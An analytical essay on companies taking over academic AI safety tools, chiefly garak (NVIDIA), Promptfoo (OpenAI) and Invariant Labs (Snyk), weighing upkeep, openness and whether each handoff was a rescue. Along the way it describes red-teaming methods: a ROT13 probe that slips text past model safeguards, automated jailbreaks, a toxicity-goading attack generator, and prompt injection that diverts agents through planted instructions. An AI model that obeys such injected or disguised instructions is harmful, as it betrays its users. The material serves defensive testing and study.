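# Company takeovers of academic AI safety tools: maintenance, openness, neutrality and frequency

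## How a safety tool becomes abandoned, and what a company takes over

AI safety tools are programs for testing, explaining or protecting AI systems. They include security scanners that send hostile prompts to a language model and record how often they succeed, audits for social bias, and libraries for examining a model's inner workings. Many began as the work of one academic or engineer, who put the code in a public repository, usually on GitHub, under a licence that lets other people use and change it. The repository also holds the code's history and a list of faults that users report.

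The code then needs a maintainer, someone who has the right to review proposed changes, fix faults and publish releases, and who does so regularly. A project becomes abandoned when its maintainers stop doing this work, whether or not they announce it. The repository of LLMFuzzer, a testing tool for language models, for example, opens with a notice that the project "is no longer actively maintained" and an invitation to fork it, meaning to copy the code and develop the copy separately.

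It is harder to tell whether a project has been abandoned when its maintainers haven't said so. CleverHans, a library for attacking machine-learning models in order to test them, had more than 6,400 stars (GitHub's public bookmarks) in January 2026, yet its main code had not changed for at least 180 days. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) calls such a project inactive and keeps the word "abandoned" for cases with an explicit statement or a formally archived repository, because finished software may need few changes. That caution is sensible in general, but less so for safety tools, which have to work with models that other people keep replacing.

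### Why the upkeep falls to one or two people

Universities and funders mostly pay for new things. *pymatgen* (2026), an account of fifteen years' work on a widely used materials-science library, reports that academic volunteers develop the library in time they also need for publishing and teaching, and that grant agencies strongly favour novel research over maintenance. Although the library has a steady supply of new contributors, a few core developers do most of the maintenance, and a tool with a single author has much less spare capacity.

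Career incentives also discourage maintenance. *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, a US study, finds that the lack of clear career incentives makes research software development unsustainable. Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise* describes a 2025 workshop where participants complained of funders who support development but not maintenance, and of universities that encourage a series of papers and treat software as an add-on. Participants disagreed about students. One spoke of an "army of students" glad to do the routine work, while others worried about constant turnover. Both views can be right, because a student can fix a fault within weeks but needs much longer to learn a codebase well enough to judge other people's changes, and may be close to graduating by then.

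A typical academic tool is developed most actively around the time its paper is published. Owotogbe and colleagues note that development tied to a publication or a funding cycle may decline once the research ends. It's often unclear who should step in then, since the researcher, the university and the funder may each have some claim to own the software, but none has a clear duty to maintain it.

Offers of help don't solve this by themselves, because somebody has to review them. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer recounts becoming the part-time primary maintainer of TransformerLens, a library for studying what happens inside language models, and answering every open pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) within about a month. Many had waited a long time for any reply, and around 30, from some 20 contributors, went into the code. The project had lacked a person with the authority and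 time to accept work that contributors had already done. Succession in a project like this can also depend on personal connections. Meyer later needed to step back, and Larson (2026), who had come to the project through earlier work with Meyer, describes in *TransformerLens 3.0* becoming primary maintainer in February 2026.

### How a neglected scanner stops working

garak, a scanner for weaknesses in language models that a professor started and NVIDIA now backs, has a design that makes the problem easy to follow. A *generator* connects to the system under test, a *probe* sends it prompts, and a *detector* scores the replies. Imagine a scanner with the same design that nobody has updated for a year.

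The scanner's generator calls a commercial model by name. When the provider retires that model, every request fails from the shutdown date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) found that applications nearly always have the model's name written directly into their source code, so a person has to edit the code before they work again. If the scanner crashes, the user knows something is wrong. It is worse if the scanner keeps running. Kim describes programs whose error handlers turned the failed request into an empty result or a plausible answer, including a breed-identification feature that returned "Golden Retriever" every time. In a scanner, the detector gives an empty reply a zero because it contains nothing harmful. The report then shows a pass, and the user concludes that the model is safe even though it never answered.

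Detectors can also stop working when an outside service they depend on shuts down. garak's reference documentation lists a family of detectors that send each reply to Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxic content such as insults and threats. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to an alternative. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, so many other projects face the same deadline. The damage to garak should be small because these detectors are off by default and its maintainers can remove or replace them, whereas in an abandoned scanner they would stay in the code and fail.

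A user cannot always work out what has gone wrong with a neglected tool. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers audited their own study of language models, reports that providers withdrew four of the eight tested model variants a month after the measurements. For an earlier failure, the surviving evidence was not enough to tell whether the cause was a fault in the model, a fault at the provider, a timeout or an error in the test code. Those researchers had written the test code themselves, and someone using another team's neglected scanner would have less information to work from.

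The probes also become outdated, because researchers keep publishing new attacks and developers train their models against the old ones. A scanner with last year's prompts can still run without errors and give a reassuring score, but that score covers only last year's attacks.

### What can change hands

Saying that a company "took over" a tool can mean several things, because the parts of a project can be transferred separately.

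| Part | What control of it allows |
|---|---|
| The author's employment | Setting how much working time the author gives the tool |
| The repository | Accepting or refusing changes, and appointing maintainers |
| Publishing rights on the package index | Issuing the version that users receive when they install the tool by name |
| Copyright | Offering the code under new terms |
| The name | Deciding which software may carry it |
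| The website | Setting the official documentation and contact address |
| The user community | Nothing by right: users follow a tool or leave it |

The right to publish a tool on a package index is easy to overlook. A package index is a public catalogue from which an installer fetches software, such as PyPI for Python. The install command fetches whatever the holder of the publishing rights uploaded last, even if the repository contains something else. A company could therefore control a tool's repository while a former maintainer still controlled what most users run.

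garak is a good illustration of how mixed the bundle can be. On its PyPI page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the repository is under NVIDIA's GitHub account and the address for questions is an NVIDIA one, but the copyright line names Leon Derczynski, the professor who started the project. There is a Discord server for users. The tool also has a website of its own, NVIDIA's *garak*, with the explanation that NVIDIA backs garak but that a research-led project "doesn't get a homepage there". Even the employment is mixed: NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski* lists both a post as principal research scientist at the company and a professorship at ITU Copenhagen.

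A copyright line is a notice, and whoever it names may well not own all the code beneath it. Code that employees write as part of their job usually belongs to the employer unless a contract says otherwise.

### The routes of handoff

A handoff is a lasting transfer of responsibility for a tool from its first author to another person or organization. It is a corporate adoption if a company ends up paying the maintainers and controlling the repository. Full or partial corporate adoption happens in four main ways, which transfer different parts of the bundle.

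**The company hires the author, who brings the tool along.** This happened with garak. The company gets someone who knows why the code is written as it is and whom users already trust. It may get little else by contract, at least at first. The tool still depends on one person, who now reports to a manager with other projects to staff.

**The company buys a start-up that the author built around the tool.** This can be the most complete route, because one deal can transfer the copyright, name, website and employment contracts. But the buyer may mainly want the staff or a commercial product, and then the open tool survives only if someone at the company cares about it.

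**The company copies the code.** A company doesn't need to ask if the code has a permissive licence, which lets others build closed products from it. LLMFuzzer has such a licence, so any company could accept its invitation. The company would get the code but not the right to publish under the old name, and it would gain users only if they chose to switch. A copy becomes a handoff only if the original author stops maintaining the tool and its users switch to the copy. According to NVIDIA's website for garak, many companies have built products on the tool, but that doesn't make any of them responsible for fixing it.

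**The author donates the tool.** The repository, and perhaps the name and copyright, go to another organisation, which neither hires the author nor buys the tool. The recipient can be a company or a foundation. Companies also donate tools. In 2020, IBM contributed its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences for machine-learning models, to a Linux Foundation body. That kind of transfer is a handoff but not a corporate adoption.

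### Three tests for calling a handoff a rescue

A handoff is a rescue if the tool would probably have been abandoned without it. This is hard to verify because we can't observe what would have happened if the company had not taken over the tool. Three questions make it easier to check whether a handoff was a rescue.

Evidence that a tool was in danger of being abandoned should date from before the handoff, such as a growing number of unanswered reports, a long gap since the last release, a grant about to end, a sole maintainer about to leave, or a failed search for a successor. Later recollections from the company or the author count for less, since both look better if the handoff was a rescue. Popularity doesn't settle whether a tool was in danger either, as CleverHans shows.

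A professor who takes a job in industry may have less time for a university project. When a company hires a tool's author, the job offer can therefore create the risk of abandonment that the company then gets credit for removing. The fair comparison is with the same author still at the university, without the offer and with whatever money and students were left. If that author would have kept maintaining the tool, it was not in danger of being abandoned.

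**Did the company supply the upkeep that followed?** That depends on who did the reviews, fixes and releases, and who paid for their time. If volunteers did most of this work, or the author kept doing it on evenings and weekends, the company mainly provided a new place to host the tool. A burst of activity after a handoff isn't enough to show that the company supported the upkeep, since TransformerLens had one when a part-time maintainer started answering its contributors.

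After a takeover, a tool is still the one its users relied on if they can do the same job with it, on the same systems and on terms they can accept. The tool itself has to change, because a safety tool that never changes soon stops working. Larson's release of TransformerLens replaced the whole method of loading models, but it kept existing code running through a compatibility layer, so users could move at their own pace. A company that keeps the name but puts it on a paid service, or on a scanner that now tests only the company's own models, is maintaining a different product.

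Tarn is an invented example of a scanner for AI models, written by one doctoral student. The grant ended in January, the last release is nine months old, and 40 bug reports are unanswered. The student has accepted a hospital job that leaves no time for Tarn and has publicly asked for someone to take it over. Two people replied, but both backed out after seeing the code. In June a cloud company hires the student to work on Tarn and adds a second engineer. The two replace the names of retired models, work through the bug reports and publish a release every month. The licence stays the same, old commands still run, and Tarn still scans models from the company's competitors.

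Tarn passes because the signs of danger all predate the company's offer, the student was leaving anyway, two paid employees did the work that followed, and users kept the scanner they had. The claim that Tarn was already in danger is the most open to challenge. If either volunteer had been ready to take over, the company would have improved Tarn's prospects without rescuing it.

Another invented example is a bias audit called Fairlead. A professor maintains it with four colleagues at three universities. They publish a release every two months, and their grant has three years left. A company hires the professor and moves the repository to its own account. Over the next year, code changes double, with nearly all of them coming from employees, and the company announces that it has secured Fairlead's future.

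The company does maintain Fairlead, which would look more successful than Tarn on a chart of code changes. But there is no evidence from before the handoff that the four remaining maintainers would have stopped, so Fairlead fails the first test. That is enough to rule out a rescue, though the handoff might still have helped users. In the second year, the company removes the connections to competitors' models and puts the full audit reports behind a paid account, so Fairlead also fails the third test. A hospital that used Fairlead to compare suppliers has to keep running the last version from before the change and repair it whenever a supplier retires a model.

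## Garak's move from a professor's project to NVIDIA

Leon Derczynski, who worked at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU), wrote garak in the spring of 2023 during a sabbatical at the University of Washington. The repository dates from 10 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, and the first public release came on 13 June. The name is short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does.

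At the time, a security tester who wanted to try a published attack on a language model usually had to start from the researchers' code, which often needed many changes before it would run on other models. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *garak: A Framework for Security Probing Large Language Models*. They wanted garak to let people with little machine learning experience run such attacks against any model. They took inspiration from Nmap, a long-established program that finds the machines on a network by sending out packets and analysing the replies. Collecting many researchers' attacks in one place made garak useful but gave its maintainers far more to keep up to date.

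### One scan from start to finish

The paper includes extracts from a scan of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, an OpenAI model. To start a scan, the user names the target on the command line, and garak loads the matching generator, in this case the one for OpenAI's service. Any Python function that takes text and returns text can be a target, so it doesn't have to be a commercial model or even a language model.

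A component called the harness then runs the probes, by default every active one. The InjectROT13 probe tests whether an attacker can get text past a model's safeguards by disguising it in ROT13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. The probe's prompt presents a line in this code as a secure system message and tells the model to decode it. Users can also add a *buff*, which alters prompts before they reach the model, for example by paraphrasing or lowercasing them. In this scan the harness asked for ten replies to each prompt, since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

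In one reply the model wrote "You other brothers can't deny", the decoded line. The probe's detector, DecodeMatch, compares the reply with the original text. The two matched, so the reply scored 1, a hit. The line is harmless, but a model that decodes and repeats it might do the same with harmful text.

garak writes every attempt to a report file, with the prompt, the replies and the scores. It copies the hits to a separate log, which had 11,426 entries for this scan. At the end it produces a web page that groups the results by type of risk and puts the probes with the highest success rates first.

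Detectors are probably the hardest part to keep accurate. One of them, MitigationBypass, looks for stock phrases that models use to decline a request, and counts any reply without them as a successful attack. In the sample scan, it flagged a reply claiming that radon, a radioactive gas, is essential for healthy bones. But if developers train their next model to decline in different words, the detector will count refusals as successful attacks until somebody updates the list of phrases. Derczynski and colleagues warn that people may have to label replies from each new model before anyone can measure a detector's accuracy. Somebody who contributes a single probe is unlikely to do that, so the work falls to the tool's maintainers.

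### NVIDIA's staff arrived before the repository moved

The usual date for NVIDIA's takeover is November 2024, when the repository moved from Derczynski's personal account (leondz/garak) to NVIDIA's (NVIDIA/garak). Ecosyste.ms created its entry for the new address on 18 November. NVIDIA had probably been involved for almost a year by then.

The first trace of garak's move to NVIDIA is in the notes for release 0.9.0.10, from December 2023, in a copy kept by Safety CLI, a service that tracks changes to Python packages. A new contributor, "drazvan", added a connection to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling what a language-model application may say. The handle probably belongs to Razvan Dinu, who co-wrote the paper that introduced NeMo Guardrails. Erick Galinkin contributed an automated jailbreak method and two buffs to the same release.

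Derczynski, Galinkin and a third developer, Jeffrey Martin, have NVIDIA email addresses in their June 2024 paper, so all three had joined the company by then, though any of them may have started months earlier. Galinkin and Martin had both worked at the security company Rapid7. Galinkin led AI research there, according to NVIDIA's staff biography, *Erick Galinkin*, and Martin's old GitHub profile lists it as a former employer. The profile also describes Martin as a contributor to Metasploit, a framework for testing attacks on ordinary computer systems. garak's documentation compares the scanner to Metasploit, so Martin had already worked on the kind of tool that garak was meant to become.

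That August, NVIDIA (2024) described Derczynski and Galinkin as its researchers in an account of the summer's security conferences, but directed readers to the code at leondz/garak. In September, the IT University of Copenhagen reported in *ITU researcher develops software to secure Large Language Models* that Derczynski now maintained garak "with a team at NVIDIA". So NVIDIA had taken on most of the work at least two months before it took over the repository.

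Release 0.10.0 came out in autumn 2024 under the old address. Its notes, in a copy from Safety CLI, list 50 changes. People with NVIDIA addresses made 46 of them (Derczynski 32, Martin 12 and Galinkin two). One change connected garak to NVIDIA's vision models, and another documented the existing NVIDIA connections. But Derczynski also updated the connection to OpenAI's models, and outside contributors added connections to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

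Much of the rest was housekeeping. Fifteen of the changes were to the documentation, including a clearer statement of the project's scope and a revised guide for contributors. Martin added templates for reporting bugs and proposing changes. The team seems to have been preparing for more outside help, and perhaps for the move.

Users had to do very little when garak moved. In December 2024, NVIDIA told people who had already copied the repository to change one setting so that their updates would come from the new address. The install command stayed the same, and garak had been under the Apache 2.0 licence since at least June. Derczynski's own garak.ai address was still the contact for questions in May 2025, but a company address has since replaced it.

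This order of events makes November 2024 a poor dividing line, because comparing garak before and after the move mostly means comparing two periods when NVIDIA already employed the main developers.

### The maintenance record

With that caution, these are the dated figures for each side of the move.

| Measure | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 0.9 on 13 June 2023; 0.9.0.10 in December 2023; 0.10.0 in autumn 2024 | 0.12.0 on 1 July 2025; 0.13.0 in September 2025; 0.17.0 on 9 September 2026; 0.18.0 by December 2026 |
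| Probes | Just under 120 in August 2024 | More than 190 in December 2026 |
| Contributors | 28, probably in 2024 | 71 in February 2026; 99 in November 2026 |
| Open issues | – | 351 in May 2025 |
| Merged changes | – | 45 from 17 September to 16 November 2026 |

garak is clearly not abandoned. Whether upkeep got faster after the move is much less clear, and some of the figures point the other way.

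In August 2024, about fifteen months after Derczynski created the repository, NVIDIA reported that garak had just under 120 probes, or nearly eight new probes a month. Some 28 months later, NVIDIA's current package page gives a figure of more than 190, so the rate since then has been between two and three a month. I wouldn't expect the early rate to last under any owner, since the first probes included many attacks that other researchers had already published. The count also depends on how finely the developers divide attacks into probes. In the 2024 paper, each of more than a dozen ways of encoding a hidden message is a separate probe.

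Version numbers aren't much help either, because the steps differ in size. Derczynski took garak from 0.9 to 0.9.0.10 in about six months, in what look like ten small steps. The move from 0.10.0 to 0.18.0 took eight larger steps over about two years, not counting any minor releases in between.

GitHub numbers bug reports and proposed changes in a single sequence, so the highest number in a set of release notes shows roughly how many items people had opened by then. It was 389 in December 2023, 969 in autumn 2024, and 1278 in the notes for 0.12.0, which SourceForge (2025) hosts. That is roughly 55 to 60 new items a month before the move and 35 to 40 a month after it. The slower rate isn't necessarily bad, because the developers open many of the items themselves and a more mature tool may need fewer changes. But there is no sign of a surge in activity when the repository changed hands.

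The content of the changes is better evidence of upkeep than their number. In June 2024, Derczynski and colleagues listed garak's English-only probes as a limitation. The release notes for version 0.12.0 list support for Google's translation service and a progress display for translation tasks. The same release removed the connection to OctoAI, a model-hosting service, and prepared garak for a newer version of Python. Since then the developers have added connections to Amazon's Bedrock service and IBM's watsonx.

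Some parts of garak have had less attention. Its attack generator is a small language model that writes hostile prompts in response to the target's replies. Derczynski and colleagues built it from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and trained it on public records of people goading a chatbot. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. They noted that the training data was already somewhat stale, because model developers use the same records to make their models safer. In May 2025 the project's documentation still described the generator as a prototype that used a simple GPT-2. The current documentation still illustrates garak's results by comparing ChatGPT with a variant of GPT-3.

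Garak's release process also has a weakness. PyPI, the package index, lets developers attach a verifiable record of where a published file came from. Garak 0.18.0 has no such record, so users can't confirm from PyPI that the package matches the code in NVIDIA's repository. This matters more for garak than for most small projects because it is a security tool backed by a large company.

The figure of 351 open issues, from Ecosyste.ms, does not show whether the backlog was growing or shrinking, because there is no matching count from before the move. GitHub's count also includes proposed changes as well as bug reports, and a popular project attracts more of both. Later counts will be harder to interpret because in mid-2025 Derczynski added an automatic process that closes inactive items unless they carry certain labels, such as one for high priority. A falling count could then mean that the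 maintainers had fixed more faults, or that the people who reported them had stopped replying.

Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, a page of statistics on the repository, shows daily activity for the most recent period. The maintainers merged 45 changes in 61 days, all on 15 of those days. They merged none in the last two weeks of September and eleven on 6 November. That is a healthy rate, but the uneven timing suggests that a few people review contributions in batches when they have time.

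### How much still depends on Derczynski

An abandoned tool often had a single maintainer who left, so it matters whether NVIDIA has spread the work. Ecosyste.ms publishes a measure called the development distribution score. To calculate it, take the share of all commits (saved changes to the code) made by the most active person, and subtract that share from one:

score = 1 − (commits by the most active person ÷ all commits)

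A project with one developer scores 0, and a project with many equal contributors scores close to 1. With 1,287 commits by 28 people, garak scores 0.264. The most active contributor, almost certainly Derczynski, therefore made 1,287 × (1 − 0.264), or about 947 commits, which is 74% of the total. The other 27 made about 340, an average of fewer than 13 each.

This score is probably out of date, though. Ecosyste.ms last updated its entry in May 2025 but doesn't date its count of 1,287 commits. In February 2026, AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, reported more than 3,500 commits and 71 contributors. If the Ecosyste.ms count were from May 2025, the project would have gone from about 54 commits a month in its first two years to almost 250 a month in the next nine months. The count is far more likely to be from 2024 or earlier, in which case the score describes garak before the move,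 when one person did about three-quarters of the work.

Release notes give a more recent picture, because they name the author of each change.

| Release | Changes listed | Derczynski | Martin | Galinkin | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.0.10, December 2023 | 16 | 13 (81%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.10.0, autumn 2024 | 50 | 32 (64%) | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.12.0, July 2025 | 24 | 8 (33%) | 8 | 1 | 7 |

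Derczynski's share of the listed changes fell from four-fifths to one-third in about eighteen months. A score calculated the same way from these changes would rise from 0.19 to 0.67. The figures cover only three releases, and a listed change can be anything from a missing line break to a new family of probes. The list also leaves out reviewing, the hardest part of a maintainer's job to hand over. Even so, the drop is large, and some of it came before the repository moved, as Martin took on more of the work.

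I think the clearest benefit of NVIDIA's involvement is that garak came to depend less on Derczynski. At the end of 2023, nobody else had made more than two of the changes in the latest release, so there was no obvious replacement if he stopped work. By July 2025, Martin was contributing as much as Derczynski and could plausibly have kept the project going without him.

Garak is now much less vulnerable to one person leaving, but the work is still concentrated in one company. Derczynski, Martin and Galinkin together made 92% of the changes in 0.10.0 and 71% of those in 0.12.0, and some of the other contributors to 0.12.0 may also have worked for NVIDIA. A development distribution score counts the three colleagues as independent, but garak could lose them all at once if NVIDIA cut the team or moved it to another product.

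Credit for garak has shifted too. AppSec Santa describes it as a scanner "built by NVIDIA's AI Red Team", which would give newcomers no reason to suspect that it began at a university.

### Was garak in danger?

If the handoff took place in November 2024, garak fails the first test for a rescue, which requires signs of danger before the handoff. In August 2024, NVIDIA's presenters at the DEF CON hacker conference described an active repository and a chat group with over 300 members. They also named NVIDIA and Microsoft among the companies using the tool. Presenters have every reason to make their project sound active, but outsiders also saw it that way. That October, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) included garak in a comparison of four prominent scanners. The 50 changes in release 0.10.0 also suggest that the project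 was active.

All of this evidence comes from after NVIDIA hired Derczynski, so the project may have been active in August 2024 because a company was paying for it. To find out whether garak needed NVIDIA, we'd have to look at the months before the hire, which could have happened at any point up to June 2024.

The best evidence from around then is the December 2023 release. It had sixteen changes, and the project was only seven months old, so garak was certainly still being actively developed. It depended heavily on one person, whose sabbatical was over or soon would be, and academic tools often stop being updated when their authors have less time. That was a reason to expect trouble later, but there is no record of any, such as a long gap between releases or a public search for a successor.

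Without NVIDIA, Derczynski might have kept garak going part-time with help from volunteers. Its attacks would probably have become out of date, because so many separate things need updating, but a scanner can get somewhat out of date before its maintainers abandon it.

Another company might also have stepped in. Subho Majumdar, a co-author of the 2024 paper, worked at an AI start-up called vijil. An investor's announcement, Open Core Ventures' *HTTPS for AI*, describes a company, also called Garak, that sells a hosted service built on the open-source scanner. This doesn't prove that either firm would have paid for the upkeep in 2023, and commercial interest may have grown partly because NVIDIA kept the scanner current. But it is harder to argue that the scanner would have been abandoned without NVIDIA. A start-up's terms might have been worse, though. The hosted service's representative said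 that its features for AI agents, which can use tools and carry out plans, were "not part of open source". A start-up that has to sell additions to a free tool has a stronger reason to hold back improvements than a chip company does.

On balance, NVIDIA seems to have prevented problems with garak rather than revived it. While the project was healthy, NVIDIA hired its author and removed its most obvious weakness. I think it is fairly likely that garak would have slowed down at a university, but there is no direct evidence that it would probably have been abandoned.

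garak does better on the other two tests. NVIDIA's employees supplied most of the upkeep, as the release notes make plain, and the company had its own reasons to want it done. NVIDIA's biography of Derczynski says that Derczynski leads garak together with the NeMo Guardrails team. The company's software catalogue also offers garak in a ready-to-run package for NeMo Evaluator, NVIDIA's system for assessing models. If garak broke, that package would eventually break too.

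The project goes further on its website, saying that NVIDIA is garak's backer "and will continue to be." But this promise doesn't include a period, budget or number of staff, so it doesn't commit the company to much. I find the connection to NeMo Evaluator more reassuring, at least while NVIDIA cares about NeMo Evaluator.

On the third test, people who used garak in 2024 can still do the same job with it. It remains free to install under the same name, and it connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others. The documented option for choosing a target has changed from `--model_type` to `--target_type`, and garak now asks for five replies to each prompt by default instead of ten. A probe with ten tries has more chances to get at least one bad reply, so comparisons between this year's results and an old report need to account for that setting. Garak could still be biased if NVIDIA's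 ownership affects which weaknesses it looks for, but this test doesn't cover that.

### Growth that might have come anyway

garak's popularity has grown a great deal since the move. It had 4,420 stars in May 2025 and 6,938 in February 2026, and Trendshift put it at about 10,000 in November 2026. Forks rose from 436 to about 1,500 between May 2025 and November 2026. It would be easy to credit NVIDIA with this, and the company's name surely helped.

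But over the same period many more businesses started using language models, and more of their security staff looked for ways to test them. A good free scanner would have gained users under almost any owner. More users also bring more contributors, so the rise from 28 to 99 contributors may be due as much to demand as to anything NVIDIA did. Growth in stars has also been fairly smooth, at about 280 a month between May 2025 and February 2026 and about 380 a month in the autumn of 2026. A sharp jump in November 2024 would have been better evidence that the move had an effect, although NVIDIA's publicity alone might have caused one.

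To separate the two explanations, we'd need a near-identical tool that stayed at a university, and there isn't one. The other three scanners that Brokman and colleagues compared all come from companies: PyRIT from Microsoft, CyberSecEval from Meta, and Giskard from a start-up of the same name. Meta's collection of security tools, PurpleLlama, has about 4,500 stars on Trendshift, less than half of garak's total, so a large company's backing doesn't guarantee popularity. LLMFuzzer is a better comparison because it is an independent tool for the same job, and its maintainers abandoned it. But it may have failed because too few people wanted it, in which case a company wouldn't have saved it.

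## Safety tools that reached a large company through the purchase of a start-up

garak went straight from a professor's account to NVIDIA's, but other safety tools passed through a start-up before they reached a large company.

Promptfoo, a program for testing applications built on language models, is the best-documented example. Its repository dates from 28 April 2023, twelve days before garak's, according to Ecosyste.ms. Promptfoo's author, Ian Webster, was an engineer rather than an academic. He led the language-model team at the chat service Discord and wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Existing security scanners couldn't test for problems like prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

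To use Promptfoo, a developer writes a short file listing the prompts, the models to test and the expected answers. In an example from *OpenAI*, a page of Promptfoo's documentation, a model has to label customers' messages as billing or technical. The test fails unless the model labels "I was charged twice for my subscription" as billing. Promptfoo can also send hostile messages to an application, analyse why some of them worked, and use that analysis to write better ones.

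### Promptfoo was healthy before OpenAI bought it

Webster and Michael D'Angelo turned the project into a company in 2024. According to The Next Web, it raised $5 million in its first round and another $18.4 million by July 2025. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo wrote that the company had 23 employees and that more than 350,000 developers had used its tool, with 130,000 active each month. They also wrote that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, relied on it.

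These are the sellers' own figures. The last one, a quarter of the list, is 125 companies, but in July 2025 Promptfoo said that over 30 of them were running its paid platform. Unless sales grew very fast after that, many of those teams were using the free version.

Promptfoo was clearly not close to being abandoned when OpenAI bought it. It had been most fragile in 2023, when its upkeep depended on one engineer's spare time, but founding a company solved that problem about two years before the purchase. Ecosyste.ms lists 20 versions released in the first four weeks of August 2024.

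A popular tool can lose its maintainers if the start-up behind it runs out of investors' money before it makes a profit, raises more or finds a buyer. But there is no sign that Promptfoo was short of money when it was sold to OpenAI, eight months after raising $18.4 million. The sale therefore fails the first test for a rescue, more clearly than garak's move did.

### OpenAI's promises and the record since

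OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March and planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside businesses. A notice in Promptfoo's project description dates the move to 16 March. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source project, and The Next Web also reports a pledge to keep its current licence. Webster and D'Angelo promised that the project would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". None of these promises included a duration, a budget or a number of staff, and neither did NVIDIA's promise to garak.

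OpenAI gained control of the repository promptfoo/promptfoo by buying the company that ran it, and the repository stayed at its old address. In June 2026 the project's settings still directed donations to "typpo", the personal account where the project began.

| Measure | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Versions published | 20 from 1 to 28 August 2024 | 4 from 28 April to 28 May 2026 |
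| Stars | 3,018 in May 2024 | 21,987 in June 2026 |
| Forks | 201 in May 2024 | 1,947 in June 2026 |
| Open issues | 68 in May 2024 | 318 in June 2026 |

The drop in releases is probably no cause for alarm. The dates in the table are almost two years apart, and the developers seem to have moved to fewer, larger releases before the sale. *promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12* (2026), the release notes for a version from 12 January, lists eight new features. By late April the package had reached version 0.121.9, according to *promptfoo*, a page from the package-monitoring service Socket. The numbering implies at least eleven releases in fifteen weeks, or about three a month, so the four in May were normal for 2026.

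Commits also continued. Promptfoo's repository had 8,187 in April 2026, and another user's copy of it had 8,699 in August. The copy's owner may have added a few of the roughly 500 new commits, but most probably came from the original project. That would be over a hundred a month, a lot for any open-source tool.

Promptfoo seems to have stopped writing monthly summaries of its new features. Its *Release Notes* has a readable summary for every month from July 2025 to January 2026, but in April 2026 the January summary was still the newest. The full list of changes remained on GitHub, so users could still look up what had changed, though less conveniently.

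By November, Promptfoo's documentation covered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, so someone was still updating it eight months after the purchase. But OpenAI has a strong incentive to support its own models promptly, and the promise to support many providers is harder to check. In June, the repository's description still mentioned comparing GPT with Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. OpenAI hadn't removed its competitors, but this doesn't show how quickly new Claude or Gemini models work in Promptfoo. The tool's built-in grading also uses an OpenAI model by default, which matters more for neutrality than for upkeep.

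### OpenAI closed its own testing service

In June 2026, OpenAI gave Promptfoo's users a more practical reason to expect continued upkeep. On 3 June it told developers that it would close Evals, a hosted service where they could store tests of their applications and run them from a web dashboard. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's schedule of withdrawn products, lists 31 October as the date existing tests become read-only and 30 November as the shutdown date. Its column for replacements tells users to "Migrate to Promptfoo". *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reported the same schedule the day after the deadline.

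In a migration guide published with the notice, OpenAI (2026) tells developers to rebuild each test by hand in a Promptfoo file, with its prompts, models, test cases and scoring rules, then run it again and compare the results with what they expected. Scores based on text similarity may not match the old ones, and developers need to recheck any test in which one model grades another before they rely on it. Gonzales warns that missing the deadline could be worse, because a test that never ran may not stop a faulty product from being released.

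OpenAI's recommendation of Promptfoo is better evidence of future upkeep than the promises in March, because OpenAI now has more to lose if Promptfoo deteriorates. Customers who followed its advice would have to move their tests again, and they would know OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI also no longer offers a hosted Evals service that could take its engineers' time away from Promptfoo.

On the other hand, when OpenAI no longer wanted Evals, it gave customers just under six months' notice and a guide to doing the move themselves. It could treat Promptfoo the same way if Frontier's built-in testing made the free version seem unnecessary. Promptfoo's users would then be better off than Evals users, because the program runs on their own machines. They could keep the last version, and anyone could fork it.

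The closure also makes Promptfoo's later usage figures harder to interpret. Any growth after June 2026 will include people OpenAI sent to Promptfoo, so a rise in downloads won't show that the tool has improved under its new owner.

### Snyk bought a university spin-off, but perhaps not its benchmark

The case of Invariant Labs is closer to that of the academic tools that need rescuing. The company was founded in 2024 as a spin-off from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. On 24 June 2025 Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, announced that it had bought Invariant for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

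*Snyk acquires Invariant Labs* (2025), a post on a personal blog, lists AgentDojo among Invariant's research. AgentDojo is a standard set of tests, or benchmark, for AI agents that use tools such as email. It measures how well an agent completes its tasks and how often an attacker can divert it by planting instructions in the material it reads. According to the post, the benchmark showed that making agents more secure can make them less useful.

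Snyk seems to have wanted other things from the deal. Invariant's main product was Guardrails, software that enforces security rules on agents while they run. Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025) reports that the purchase would bring such safeguards into Snyk's AI Trust Platform. Snyk also used the purchase to set up a research arm, Snyk Labs, according to CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition*. Snyk's announcement still pointed readers to Invariant's research and tools.

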